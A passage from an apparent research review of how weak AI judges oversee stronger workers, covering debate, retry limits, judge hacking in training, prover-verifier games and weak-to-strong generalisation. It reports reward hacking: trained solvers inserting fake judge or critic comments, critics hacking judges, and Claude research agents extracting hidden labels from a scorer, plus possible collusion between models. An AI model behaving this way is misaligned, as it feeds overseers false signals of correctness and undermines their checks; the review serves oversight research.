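Part of the disagreement comes from what debate is compared with. A consultant that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a poor adviser, and Zhang and colleagues note that in earlier consultancies with human judges, many errors arose because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence. Outperforming such a consultant is weak evidence that debate would outperform a worker's ordinary report.

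Kenton and colleagues also analysed cases in which the strong model argued for the answer it chose. Without an opponent, judges mostly accepted that answer, right or wrong. With an opponent, they were much better at rejecting wrong answers but somewhat worse at accepting right ones. Whether adding an opponent helps depends on how often the worker is wrong. For example, if a worker is right 84% of the time, a judge might accept 95% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones without an opponent, but 90% and 60% with one. The opponent would then lower the judge's overall accuracy from 83% to 82% but raise the share of accepted answers that are right from 86% to 89%. An orchestrator that can retry rejected work might be better off with the opponent.

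Assigning positions also removes a useful signal. When a critic is free to agree, whether it objects is evidence, but in an assigned debate someone always objects, so the judge learns nothing from the fact that there is an objection. This is speculative, but it would explain why one message was enough for Elasky and colleagues' judges. It may also explain why Carro and colleagues' model judges, who always saw a confident argument for the false statement, gained so little.

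The kind of task matters too. A judge can trace a program on a suggested input or compare a proposed rule with the example grids, but it can't check a claim about 1970s aviation policy unless it already knows the facts or can look them up. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, the judge could not read the story, but verified quotations gave it evidence it could rely on.

The studies also differ in how accurate the judges were before the debate. Khan and colleagues' model judges started at 48% and had a lot to learn. Most of Carro and colleagues' models started above 84%, probably because they had learned the facts in training, so the debate could add little and could lead them to abandon right answers. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate works best when the gap between judge and debaters is moderate. That fits Kenton and colleagues' results but does not obviously fit the human judges,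 who presumably had the largest gap and still improved. The critic's measured advantage over the judge on the task seems a better guide to whether debate will help than a general ranking of the two models.

Faulty answer keys can also make debate look harmful. Elasky and Nakasako ran earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 Python tasks. After a debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked wrong in the answer key, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. A later review flagged problems in 57% of the tasks. In one task, the instructions were to count both the first and last day, so 1 to 10 January should be ten days, but the correct answer under the test was nine. Both debaters followed the instructions and the judge agreed with them, so they were scored as wrong.

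All of these conclusions rest on few models. Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs, Carro and colleagues used one debater throughout, and Kenton and colleagues used one in their main experiment. A different debater could change which judges appear to benefit.

### What to measure before relying on a critic

Elasky and colleagues recommend testing the critic on a small set of labelled tasks before using it. A developer could use past jobs with known outcomes and record three verdicts on each result: the orchestrator's alone, the critic's alone, and the orchestrator's after reading the critique. If the critic is no more accurate than the orchestrator alone, there is little reason to use it. If the critic is more accurate but the orchestrator does not improve after reading the critique, the developer may do better to adopt the critic's verdict directly.

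The developer should count errors on right and wrong results separately, and will need a larger sample if wrong results are rare. With the Qwen3.5-122B worker, about 26% of solutions were wrong, so 200 tasks would include about 52 wrong ones. An estimated detection rate of 67% would then have a margin of error of about 13 points. Reducing that to 5 points would take around 1,300 tasks.

A developer could also test whether the orchestrator checks critiques at all by planting false objections to correct results, such as a counterexample that the program handles properly, and counting how many the orchestrator accepts. Planting false approvals of wrong results would test for the opposite mistake. None of these studies ran exactly this test, but it takes little work and doesn't require another model to interpret the transcripts.

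The test should use the same models and instructions as the real system. Simpler instructions raised Qwen3.5-35B's macro-F1 by about 8 points after a consultancy but lowered gpt-oss-20B's by 5.5 points after a debate, partly because gpt-oss-20B more often returned verdicts in an unreadable format. The developer would also need to repeat the test after replacing the worker, since detection rates vary between workers.

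## What happens when workers are trained or selected to pass the check?

An orchestrator that rejects a result usually requests another. Suppose a worker is correct 5% of the time, and the orchestrator accepts 90% of correct results and 30% of wrong ones. Out of 1,000 results, it would accept 45 of the 50 correct ones and 285 of the 950 wrong ones. If it retries until it accepts a result, that result has about a 14% chance of being correct (45 out of 330).

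More attempts cannot raise that figure. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact formula. Write *s* for the chance that the orchestrator accepts any one attempt (here 0.33) and *c* for the share of accepted results that are correct (here 0.136). The chance of ending up with a correct result within *N* attempts is

*c* × (1 − (1 − *s*)^*N*),

which rises towards *c* and stops there.

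| Attempts allowed | At least one attempt is correct | Orchestrator accepts something | It accepts a correct result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 33% | 4.5% |
| 3 | 14% | 70% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 40% | 98% | 13.4% |
| 60 | 95% | almost 100% | 13.6% |

The worker would almost certainly produce a correct result within 60 attempts, but the orchestrator accepts a result after three attempts on average, and that result is usually wrong. The orchestrator would have to cut its false acceptance rate from 30% to about 0.5% for 90% of accepted results to be right. A proof checker that never accepts a wrong result does not limit the benefit of more attempts in this way.

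Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) point out in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that a weak model can never catch up with a strong one by retrying if the strong model's first attempts are right more often than the weak model's accepted results. This holds even if computing power is free.

Real tasks also vary in difficulty, which makes retrying riskier. Suppose that out of 100 jobs, the worker has a 90% chance of getting each of 50 right and can never do the other 50. With the same orchestrator, one attempt at each job yields about 57 accepted results, of which 71% are right. If the orchestrator retries until it has accepted a result for every job, 48% are right. The retries add about eight correct results and 35 wrong ones, because most of the jobs that need retrying are ones the worker can't do.

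Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern on the HumanEval programming tasks, where they used the original tests as the checker and a much larger set of tests to find the errors it missed. When they set the harm of accepting a wrong program at four times the benefit of accepting a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models they compared. When they set the harm high enough, the best number was zero. The models are old, but the argument applies to any checker that accepts some wrong results.

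How strict a checker should be depends on how many attempts the worker gets. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of the issues in a single attempt. Filtering those repairs with a model judge lowered the figure to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct repairs and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar's planning method chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

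Stronger workers need fewer retries, but a larger share of their wrong results gets past both tests and model judges. On HumanEval, 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak early model, passed the original tests, compared with 31% of those from GPT-4o. The stronger worker can still be the safer choice because it produces fewer wrong results.

### Keeping the highest-scoring result

An orchestrator can collect several results and keep the one its judge scores highest, instead of stopping at the first acceptable one. Success then depends on the judge's accuracy on the answers it scores highest, which can be higher or lower than its average accuracy. Iyengar tested a score that combined many judges and scoring models. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the top-scoring answer was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% when ordinary judges accepted or rejected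 answers. On GPQA's science questions, it was right about 43% of the time, worse than with a single judge's verdict (46% to 49%).

Stronger selection can even reduce accuracy. Arcadia Alignment, an AI safety research group, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem in a set and had a weaker model, Qwen3.6-35B, score them. On programming problems, picking the top-scoring solution from a larger sample led to higher scores but fewer working solutions. On ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the same procedure raised accuracy by about 20 points. So a judge that helps on one kind of task may not help on another.

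When the judge also read a critique of each solution, accuracy on the programming problems no longer fell. Picking the most damaging of ten critiques added almost no further benefit. The evidence is thin because the main experiment used only 28 questions and the judge had to give a one-word verdict without writing out any reasoning.

### Training against a fixed judge

Selection can only choose among results that the worker already produces, but training changes what it produces. Suppose a worker can't solve a certain kind of problem, and a judge catches 98% of its wrong answers. The other 2% are guesses stated with great confidence, which the judge always accepts. If a developer rewards accepted answers, only the confident guesses are rewarded, so the worker learns to write them every time. The judge then catches none of the worker's new errors, even though it hasn't changed and would still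 catch 98% of the old ones.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this by training two small Qwen2.5 workers, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems. Their only reward was a judge's confidence that their answers were correct, and the judge had no answer key.

In one problem, Randy drew 5 pictures, Peter drew 3 more than Randy, and Quincy drew 20 more than Peter. The larger worker correctly calculated 5, 8 and 28, but added them up to 31 instead of 41. A judge with 7 billion parameters accepted the answer with a score of 0.82. The other accepted errors that Wang describes were also mostly fluent solutions with a slip or a wrong setup, and contained no strange strings of text that a filter could catch.

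The table shows the smaller worker's answers to 200 new problems before and after 150 training steps. Its accuracy at the start was 33%.

| Judge | Answers accepted before | Answers accepted after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47% | 58% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 88% | 30% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 57% | 91% | 25% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 59% | 94% | 21% |
| OLMo-2-1B | 62% | 100% | 2% |

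The OLMo-2-1B judge had come to approve everything, and almost all of it was wrong, so its acceptance was no evidence of correctness. Across all 12 pairings of worker and judge, average accuracy never rose by more than four points at any stage of training.

Wang also trained both workers with the known answers as the reward. The larger worker gained about five points, so the judges seem to be why it didn't improve in the other runs. The smaller worker made no clear gain even with the known answers, but its accuracy didn't collapse.

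### The gap or the judge's own accuracy

Judge hacking may get worse as the capability gap between worker and judge grows, or it may depend mostly on how accurate the judge is. Developers often upgrade workers and keep the same orchestrator. If the gap matters more, each upgrade makes the orchestrator easier to fool, but a good judge could stay useful for longer if its own accuracy matters more.

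Wang compared the 0.5-billion-parameter worker under a 3-billion judge with the 1.5-billion worker under a 7-billion judge. A judge counted as fooled once it accepted half of the wrong answers it would originally have rejected. The 3-billion judge was about six times the size of its worker, and the 7-billion judge about five times. If this ratio determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the 7-billion judge. It was fooled after about 26 steps, and the 7-billion judge after about 90. A second comparison of this kind gave the same result.

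Across all 12 pairings, the judge's accuracy also predicted how badly training eventually fooled it (rank correlation −0.69) better than the gap did (−0.30). But the 95% interval for the difference between those correlations runs from −0.95 to 0.00, so the data don't establish that accuracy matters more. Wang calculated the gap by subtracting a measure of the worker's skill from a measure of the judge's accuracy. Because there were only two workers, the gap mostly tracks the judge's accuracy, and 12 pairings are too few to separate the two.

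The experiment is also weak evidence about judges that are less capable than their workers. Only one judge was smaller than its worker, and it was nearly as capable, solving 58.5% of the problems itself compared with the worker's 61%. All the judges were small by current standards, and none wrote out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

Judges of similar size differed greatly. Training eventually got the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters to accept 37%, 67% and 85% of the wrong answers they would originally have rejected. A developer choosing a judge for training should test how well it separates right from wrong answers instead of going by its size.

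### Training with a critic

Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a training method in 2018, but early attempts to train debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports the first success, on reading questions where each debater argued for an assigned answer. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether debate improves the worker's own answers. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model judge supplies the reward.

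The Google DeepMind team trained a worker model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed fixed. It could solve about 67% of the problems itself, slightly more than the worker could at the start, but the worker soon overtook it.

In the debate condition, one model learned to write solutions as Alice and criticise them as Bob. The judge voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, her reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25. The researchers used the known answers only to measure accuracy, except in a comparison run that used them to set the reward.

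| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge after reading Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| Known answers | 77.3% |

Debate recovered about 45% of the difference between training with the judge alone and training with the known answers. The gain is only two points, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that they overstate its certainty by treating several attempts at the same problem as independent.

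After the peak, with the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less and less related to whether the answers were right. Alice had learned to insert comments written to look as if they came from the judge or Bob. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of the solutions contained such comments. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

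With debate, the judge's performance held up much longer and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is valuable.

However, some of this stability may come from slower training. The learning rate in the debate runs was a quarter of that in the judge-only runs, and only about half of each batch trained Alice. Alice therefore had less opportunity to learn tricks in the same number of steps.

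Two simpler remedies made things worse. When the judge had to choose the better of two solutions, it was hacked faster during training because its choices depended on things other than correctness. Requiring Alice to write short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and made it fall more steeply afterwards. An orchestrator that asks for numbered steps may get work that looks easier to check but is no more reliable.

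### The critic hacks the judge too

In early runs with no limit on the length of Bob's critiques, Bob wrote more and more and won almost every debate. Accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a blog post with the same title as the paper. In response, the team penalised critiques that exceeded a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.

This limited the problem but did not eliminate it. Bob often pointed out real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but also quibbled about the wording of problems and used bold type and capital letters to demand a verdict. In some runs, Bob was told to confirm correct solutions but learned to attack them anyway, because Bob was rewarded for winning.

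Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept some dishonesty from Bob because they discard Bob after training and keep only Alice's first answer. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whether or not the client is guilty. They are less comfortable with the word limit, since it could stop Bob from explaining a subtle error that the judge needs to understand.

Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment at about the same time, with a less reassuring result. The model's solutions became more accurate, but its critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suggest the task was too easy, because the Qwen model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems and judge most of the solutions. They think this is why Wells and colleagues restricted how much the model could reason.

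In both experiments, a critic with no restrictions learned to hack the judge. The worker's accuracy can still improve, because a judge that rejects too much may still favour correct solutions over wrong ones, which gives the worker something to learn from. The hacking would be a bigger problem for an orchestrator that relied on the same judge and critic, because it would discard good work.

Kenton and colleagues also weakened their judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its replies to fewer than 50 words. Alice then learned to hack the judge faster during training, even with a critic. Letting Alice reply to Bob's critique made up for most of this, bringing Alice's accuracy close to what it had been with the stronger judge and a single critique. The experiment can't separate the effect of a wider capability gap from that of a less accurate judge, because weakening the judge caused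 both.

Preliminary runs with a critic that did not train alongside Alice were no better than runs without one. That seems to conflict with Arcadia Alignment's result, where a fixed critic provided nearly all the benefit. This is speculative, but a fixed critic may be good enough when the developer only selects among existing solutions, whereas a worker in training has time to learn what the critic misses.

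Debate training mainly gives an orchestrator a more accurate worker. It doesn't improve the check, because Bob is no longer there to help the judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest that a developer could keep Bob and run the full debate on some results to catch bad behaviour. They warn that this works only if the two models are really trying to beat each other, and that misaligned models could cooperate to fool the judge.

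### Training work to be easy to check

Another approach trains the worker to write solutions that a small model can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first rewarded a model from the GPT-4 family only for correct answers to grade-school mathematics problems, and its solutions became long and hard to follow. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and less accurate as the model's training went on.

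Their alternative is a game played over several rounds:

1. A small verifier learns to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers.
2. A larger model learns to write correct solutions that convince the verifier when its role is "helpful", and wrong solutions that convince it when its role is "sneaky".
3. The new solutions go into the verifier's training data, and the next round begins.

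The verifier therefore learns from the attacks on it, unlike the fixed judges in the other experiments. Kirchner and colleagues tested how well this worked by training separate models only to fool the verifier. When the verifier was trained with a thousandth of the computing power used for the larger model, some attacks succeeded until the fourth round. With a hundredth, no attack after the initial round succeeded within 8,000 training steps.

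That is encouraging evidence that a much weaker checker can resist a worker trained to fool it, but it covers only three kinds of attack, on problems that are easy by current standards. The verifier also had to be the right size. A verifier with a ten-thousandth of the computing power of the model it was checking made training unstable, and one as large as that model did not become harder to fool.

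People also found the helpful model's solutions easier to judge as the rounds went on, even though only the small verifier had scored them during training. By the end, the solutions were as easy to judge as those from before training and more often correct. But the model solved only about 60% of the problems, compared with 80% for the model trained purely for correctness, a loss that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

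Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoid the tax by using separate models to solve problems and to make the solutions checkable. They train the solver only to get the right answer. A translator then rewrites each solution so that a small verifier can check it, and loses reward if it changes the answer. With Llama 2 7B in both roles, the solver got 57.0% of the problems right, and 56.9% of the translated solutions were right. Kim and Lee's version of the original game reached only 22.3%.

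The 22.3% probably overstates the tax. Kim and Lee acknowledge that the model in that comparison could not reason before writing its proof, which may have held it back. They also did not test whether people, or an orchestrator outside the game, find the translations easier to check.

A translator also passes on the solver's mistakes, since its job is to keep the answer. Kim and Lee therefore penalise the translator for being convincing when the solver is wrong, so the verifier should reject the arguments given for wrong answers. This penalty requires known answers during training, as the original game does. Debate training doesn't need known answers, so it is the more natural candidate for work such as research or contract review, but Kenton and colleagues have so far tested it only on mathematics.

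## Can a weak supervisor train a strong model to do the checking?

Most of the checks so far depend on a weak model judging each result correctly. Another approach uses the weak model's judgements only as training data. The orchestrator labels a batch of worker results as right or wrong, making some mistakes. A developer then fine-tunes a stronger model on those labels, and the stronger model judges all later results. This is worth doing if the strong model's judgements are more accurate than the labels it learned from, a result researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. The weak model is called the supervisor or teacher, and the strong model is called the student.

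A student can beat its teacher because it already knows a lot about the task. Suppose the orchestrator labels 1,000 proofs and gets 300 wrong in no particular pattern. If the student can already tell sound proofs from unsound ones, that distinction matches 700 of the labels, probably more than any other simple rule, so the student may learn it and treat the other 300 as noise. But if the orchestrator approves every long proof and rejects every short one, length predicts all 1,000 labels, and the student may learn to judge proofs by length.

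### The 2023 experiments

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested the idea at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on true labels and had it label new examples. They then fine-tuned a large model on those weak labels, and a second copy of the large model on true labels to see how well it could do. Their measure is the performance gap recovered:

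PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where the ceiling is the score of the copy trained on true labels. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 72% and the ceiling model 80%, PGR is 12/20, or 0.6. A high PGR does not imply a reliable checker. With a supervisor at 60% and a ceiling of 70%, a student with a PGR of 0.9 is still wrong 31% of the time.

On 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2, a model from 2019. On chess puzzles, students recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors, but could recover more than 40% when the two models were closer in size. Results were worst on reward modelling, which means predicting which of several chatbot replies people will prefer. There, students recovered only about 10% of the gap, and almost never more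 than 20%. That is discouraging for an orchestrator, because reward modelling was the closest of the three tasks to judging open-ended work.

Burns and colleagues got much better results on the language tasks with a confidence loss, which rewards the student for trusting its own verdict when it disagrees with the supervisor. Ordinary training pulls the student's prediction towards the weak label. The confidence loss instead pulls it towards

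(1 − α) × supervisor's probability + α × student's own verdict,

where the student's verdict is rounded to 0 or 1. Suppose the supervisor gives an answer a 30% chance of being right and the student gives it 90%, which rounds to 1. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or about 0.83, so the student hardly has to change its mind. The value of α starts at zero and rises over the first fifth of training, which gives the student time to learn from the supervisor what the task is.

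For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. It had little effect or hurt performance when the two models were close in ability. None of the methods in the paper worked on all three kinds of task.

### What Claude agents found in 2026

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes an experiment in which nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents worked on this problem. The teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was one with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, a task similar to the reward modelling that had produced poor results in 2023. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents ran their own experiments, shared their findings and reached 0.97 after five days.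 Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

Wen and colleagues then tried two of the agents' methods on judging whether solutions to mathematics and programming problems were correct, as an orchestrator must. The researchers could adjust each method's settings but not the method itself. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the project, gives the best method's PGR as 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code. The code result was about twice the human-tuned one. The second-best method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgements, which were much weaker on code.

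Wen and colleagues also tried one of the methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. That method had scored 0.78 on the chat task and was not the one that reached 0.97. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what Sonnet 4 knew because they had it choose between two replies by giving a single letter, with no reasoning. They may be right, but so far the large gains have come only from small models.

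Another of the agents' methods, called Overlap Density, reached 0.75 on the chat task. It decides which weak labels to keep:

1. The strong model reads every training example, and the method records its internal representation of each one, a long list of numbers. Examples that the model treats as similar have similar numbers.
2. Each example gets four scores. They measure how well the representation predicts the weak label, how many of the example's nearest neighbours have the same weak label, how crowded that neighbourhood is, and how close the teacher's confidence is to about 89%. The last score favours labels that are neither a guess nor suspiciously certain.
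3. The method adds up the scores and keeps the best half of the examples, with equal numbers of each label.
4. The developer fine-tunes the strong model on that half.

If the teacher mislabels one example among many similar ones, the labels on the others reveal the mistake. The method helps much less if the teacher mislabels all the similar examples, because the wrong labels are then consistent with one another.

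The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. In mathematics, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually correct. In programming, they ran the solutions against tests, or grouped them by the model that wrote them and learned which groups were usually right. Some extracted true labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction and checking whether PGR rose. Anthropic says it detected and disqualified such entries.

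Even the legitimate 0.97 is probably somewhat inflated, because the agents had unlimited submissions and tuned their methods to the test set. The transfer results are better evidence that the methods work. But every step of the search depended on scores calculated from true labels, which an orchestrator doing new work would not have.

### Why disagreement can be a good sign

Suppose two essays each deserve 6 out of 10, and a teacher gives them 7 and 9. The student can't see any difference between the essays, so it fits those marks best by giving both 8. The teacher's errors are 1 and 3, for an average squared error of 5. The student's errors are both 2, for an average squared error of 4. The student differs from the teacher by one mark on each essay, so their average squared disagreement is 1, which equals the reduction in average squared error from the teacher to the student.

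This is a simple case of a misfit bound, which Charikar and colleagues proved for squared error in 2024 and other researchers later extended. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, write the general form as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement + ε.

The leftover term ε is essential because disagreeing with the teacher doesn't by itself make the student more accurate. If the student gave both essays 10, its average squared disagreement with the teacher would be 5. Without ε, the bound would imply that the student had no error, but its average squared error would be 16, so ε has to be at least 16.

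In Xu and colleagues' version, ε is essentially the student's typical distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average prediction of all the teachers that could have produced that same student. If the student matches that average, ε disappears, because the student has removed whatever was peculiar to its own teacher. They prove that this happens in one simple statistical model once the student is large enough. Other explanations also depend on something that stops the student from copying. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories assumed a student with greater capacity than its teacher, heavier or different constraints on its training, or training that stops early.

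The bound helps explain how a student can outperform its teacher, but an orchestrator can't use it to confirm that one has. The disagreement between them is easy to measure, but calculating ε requires knowing the student's distance from the truth. Xu and colleagues' result also concerns the average over many training runs, so a particular student could still be worse than its teacher.

The essay example also shows that the student can't correct the teacher's average error. The teacher's marks were two too high on average, and the student learned to mark too high by the same amount.

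### Errors that the student copies

Burns and colleagues tested how much the pattern of errors matters, using sets of weak labels that were equally accurate but wrong in different places. When they flipped labels at random, students often kept improving throughout training. When they flipped the labels of the longest examples, students quickly learned the errors. In the most extreme test, they added the supervisor's answer to every question, so the student could simply copy it. Average PGR fell from about 0.2 to 0.002 with ordinary training, and from about 0.8 to 0.05 with the confidence loss.

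Burns and colleagues found in their ordinary experiments that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones did, but they warn that this may not last. A model that is very good at predicting its supervisor's judgments could learn to do that instead of judging the work. An orchestrator's mistakes may also be easy to copy, since judges often approve work that sounds confident or looks like a derivation.

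Training for too long causes a similar problem. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) notes that several existing methods train the student to match outputs the teacher defines, so a student that fully succeeded would reproduce the teacher or something derived from it. When the gap between the models was large, Burns and colleagues' students often improved at first and then got worse before finishing one pass through the training data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment, which required true labels to find, would have made PGR 15 points higher than training to the end and 10 points higher than stopping when the student best matched held-out weak labels.

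A student can also inherit a misleading association from its teacher. Cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts, so a weak image model may rely on the background and mislabel a cow in a desert. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) analyses how the share of such unusual cases affects the student. In the paper's mathematical model, with enough weak labels, the student always beats the teacher if unusual cases are equally common in the teacher's training data and in the data it labels. If the shares differ, the student may fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited weak labels, and its advantage tends to shrink as the difference grows.

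This is an extrapolation, but replacing a worker could cause such a mismatch. Suppose the orchestrator learned to judge code from past jobs in which neatly written programs were nearly always correct. A new worker writes neatly whether or not its programs work, so neat but faulty programs become much more common. More labels from the same orchestrator might not help. Liu and colleagues got consistent improvements by retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about. This requires no true labels, but it depends on the student's confidence being a good guide.

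Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025), in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*, are more pessimistic about the standard methods. They assume that a strong model already has several ways of responding and only needs to learn how often to use each. Under that assumption, training on weak labels leaves an error that no amount of data removes, even if the strong model rewrites the labels first. They describe a procedure that avoids the error, but consider it too idealised for tasks such as mathematical reasoning.

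### Learning which weak labels to trust

If wrong labels cause the damage, one remedy is to remove them before training. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) train a small network to predict whether each of the teacher's answers is right. Its input is the teacher's internal state at the end of the answer, which can contain signs of a mistake that the text does not show. The network learns from questions with known answers, then scores the teacher's answers to new questions. The student trains only on the highest-scoring answers.

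The table shows one of their experiments, on multiple-choice questions about science and everyday situations. The teacher was Qwen3-0.6B and the student was Qwen3-14B. PGR is calculated from their accuracy figures.

| Model | Accuracy | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 52.6% | 0 |
| Student without training | 79.4% | 0.78 |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 86.0% | 0.97 |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 1.00 |
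| Student trained on true labels | 87.0% | 1 |

The filtered labels worked as well as true ones. But the second row shows that PGR can greatly overstate how much a student learned from a weak teacher, because a student that had learned nothing from this teacher would already have a PGR of 0.78. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's performance. By that measure, random weak labels recovered 87% of the possible improvement and trusted labels 101%. On chess, Burns and colleagues found that some students with very weak supervisors did worse than the same model without any training. An orchestrator's developer should therefore try asking the strong model to check the work before training it to do so.

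About 95% of the labels the filter selected were correct on MATH, a set of competition problems, but only 69% were correct on the harder OMNI-MATH. Training Qwen3-8B on the selected OMNI-MATH labels raised its score on another competition from 18.9% to 26.6%, but training it on randomly chosen weak labels raised the score to 26.0%, so the filter added little. The trust network also worked poorly when the format of the task changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

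These students learned to answer questions, not to check other models' work, so the results are only indirect evidence about training a checker. *DC-W2S* (2026) is more relevant to an orchestrator. It trains a model to check biological reasoning step by step, using the more useful parts of a noisy set of weak labels.

### What the orchestrator can't confirm

Suppose an orchestrator's labels are right 70% of the time, and the student it trained agrees with 80% of them. When the two disagree about whether a result is correct, one of them must be right. If the student is right every time they disagree, its accuracy is 90%. If it is always wrong when they disagree, its accuracy is 50%. The orchestrator can't tell these cases apart from the agreement rate, and it usually wouldn't know that its own accuracy was 70% either.

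PGR would measure how much the student improves on its supervisor, but calculating it requires true labels to score the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model. The orchestrator could try to judge its disagreements with the student itself, but in each of those cases one of them has made a mistake. In 2023 Burns and colleagues listed estimating a student's errors without labels as an open problem.

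Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that unlabelled data can't always show whether training on a supervisor's labels improves a model's predictions. Suppose a teacher gives two essays marks of 7 and 9, and a student gives them 8 and 8. If both essays deserve 6, the student is better than the teacher. If they deserve 7 and 9, the teacher is perfect and the student is worse. We can't tell which is true from the marks alone. Li and Cai construct a case with two supervisors in which unlimited unlabelled data fits two possible truths equally well. Training on the first supervisor's labels improves the predictions under one truth and worsens them under the other. Under at least one of these truths, any method without true labels will misjudge whether the training helps at least half the time.

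Li and Cai also show that the most accurate supervisor isn't always the best teacher. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The student does better when it can't represent the supervisors' largest errors, because it then can't copy them. A developer choosing among several cheap models to label the data can't rely on their accuracy alone. Li and Cai's proofs cover only students that learn in a linear way, and their experiments use synthetic data, so we don't know how often this matters in practice.

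### Using a few true labels

Li and Cai prove that the developer needs only a limited number of true labels for these decisions, and that the number depends on how many different supervisors there are to compare, not on the size of the student. In one simulation, deciding whether training would help took about 100 true labels when the question was the same for every supervisor. When the questions were independent, the number rose from 175 for two supervisors to 749 for 256.

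A developer can also save effort by having an expert label only cases where the student and the orchestrator disagree. In the earlier example, they disagree on 20% of results. If an expert examines 50 random disagreements and sides with the student in 40, the student is about 12 percentage points more accurate than the orchestrator, give or take 4 or 5. This shows whether the training helped, but it doesn't measure errors that the two models share, so the expert also has to examine some results on which they agree.

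Uzunoğlu and colleagues use a small labelled sample to decide how strict their filter should be. If *r* is the share of wrong labels among the *n* sampled examples that pass the filter, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true share is at most

*r* + √(ln(1/δ) / 2*n*).

If 2 out of 200 are wrong, for example, the true error rate is below about 10% with 95% confidence. In their test, keeping the estimated limit under 10% meant discarding 84% of the weak labels. The guarantee applies to a threshold chosen in advance, so a developer who tries many thresholds has to correct for the number tried.

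All of these methods work best when the labelled cases are a random sample of the work the student will judge, but the cases someone can label are often the easier ones, such as short proofs or programs with good tests. Burns and colleagues trained models only on easy chess puzzles, with correct labels. The models improved on the puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did about as well as without training, or slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained on easy examples often did well on the full test set. Success on easy cases is some evidence of success on hard ones, but the strength of that evidence depends on the task.

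Audits of hard cases avoid this problem if someone can eventually establish the truth, for instance by paying specialists or waiting to see whether a repair holds. The number of audits needed depends on how reliable the student has to be. To show with 95% confidence that the student accepts fewer than 1% of wrong results, an expert would have to find about 300 wrong results and see the student reject every one. If one in ten of the worker's results is wrong, the expert would have to audit about 3,000 results to find that many.

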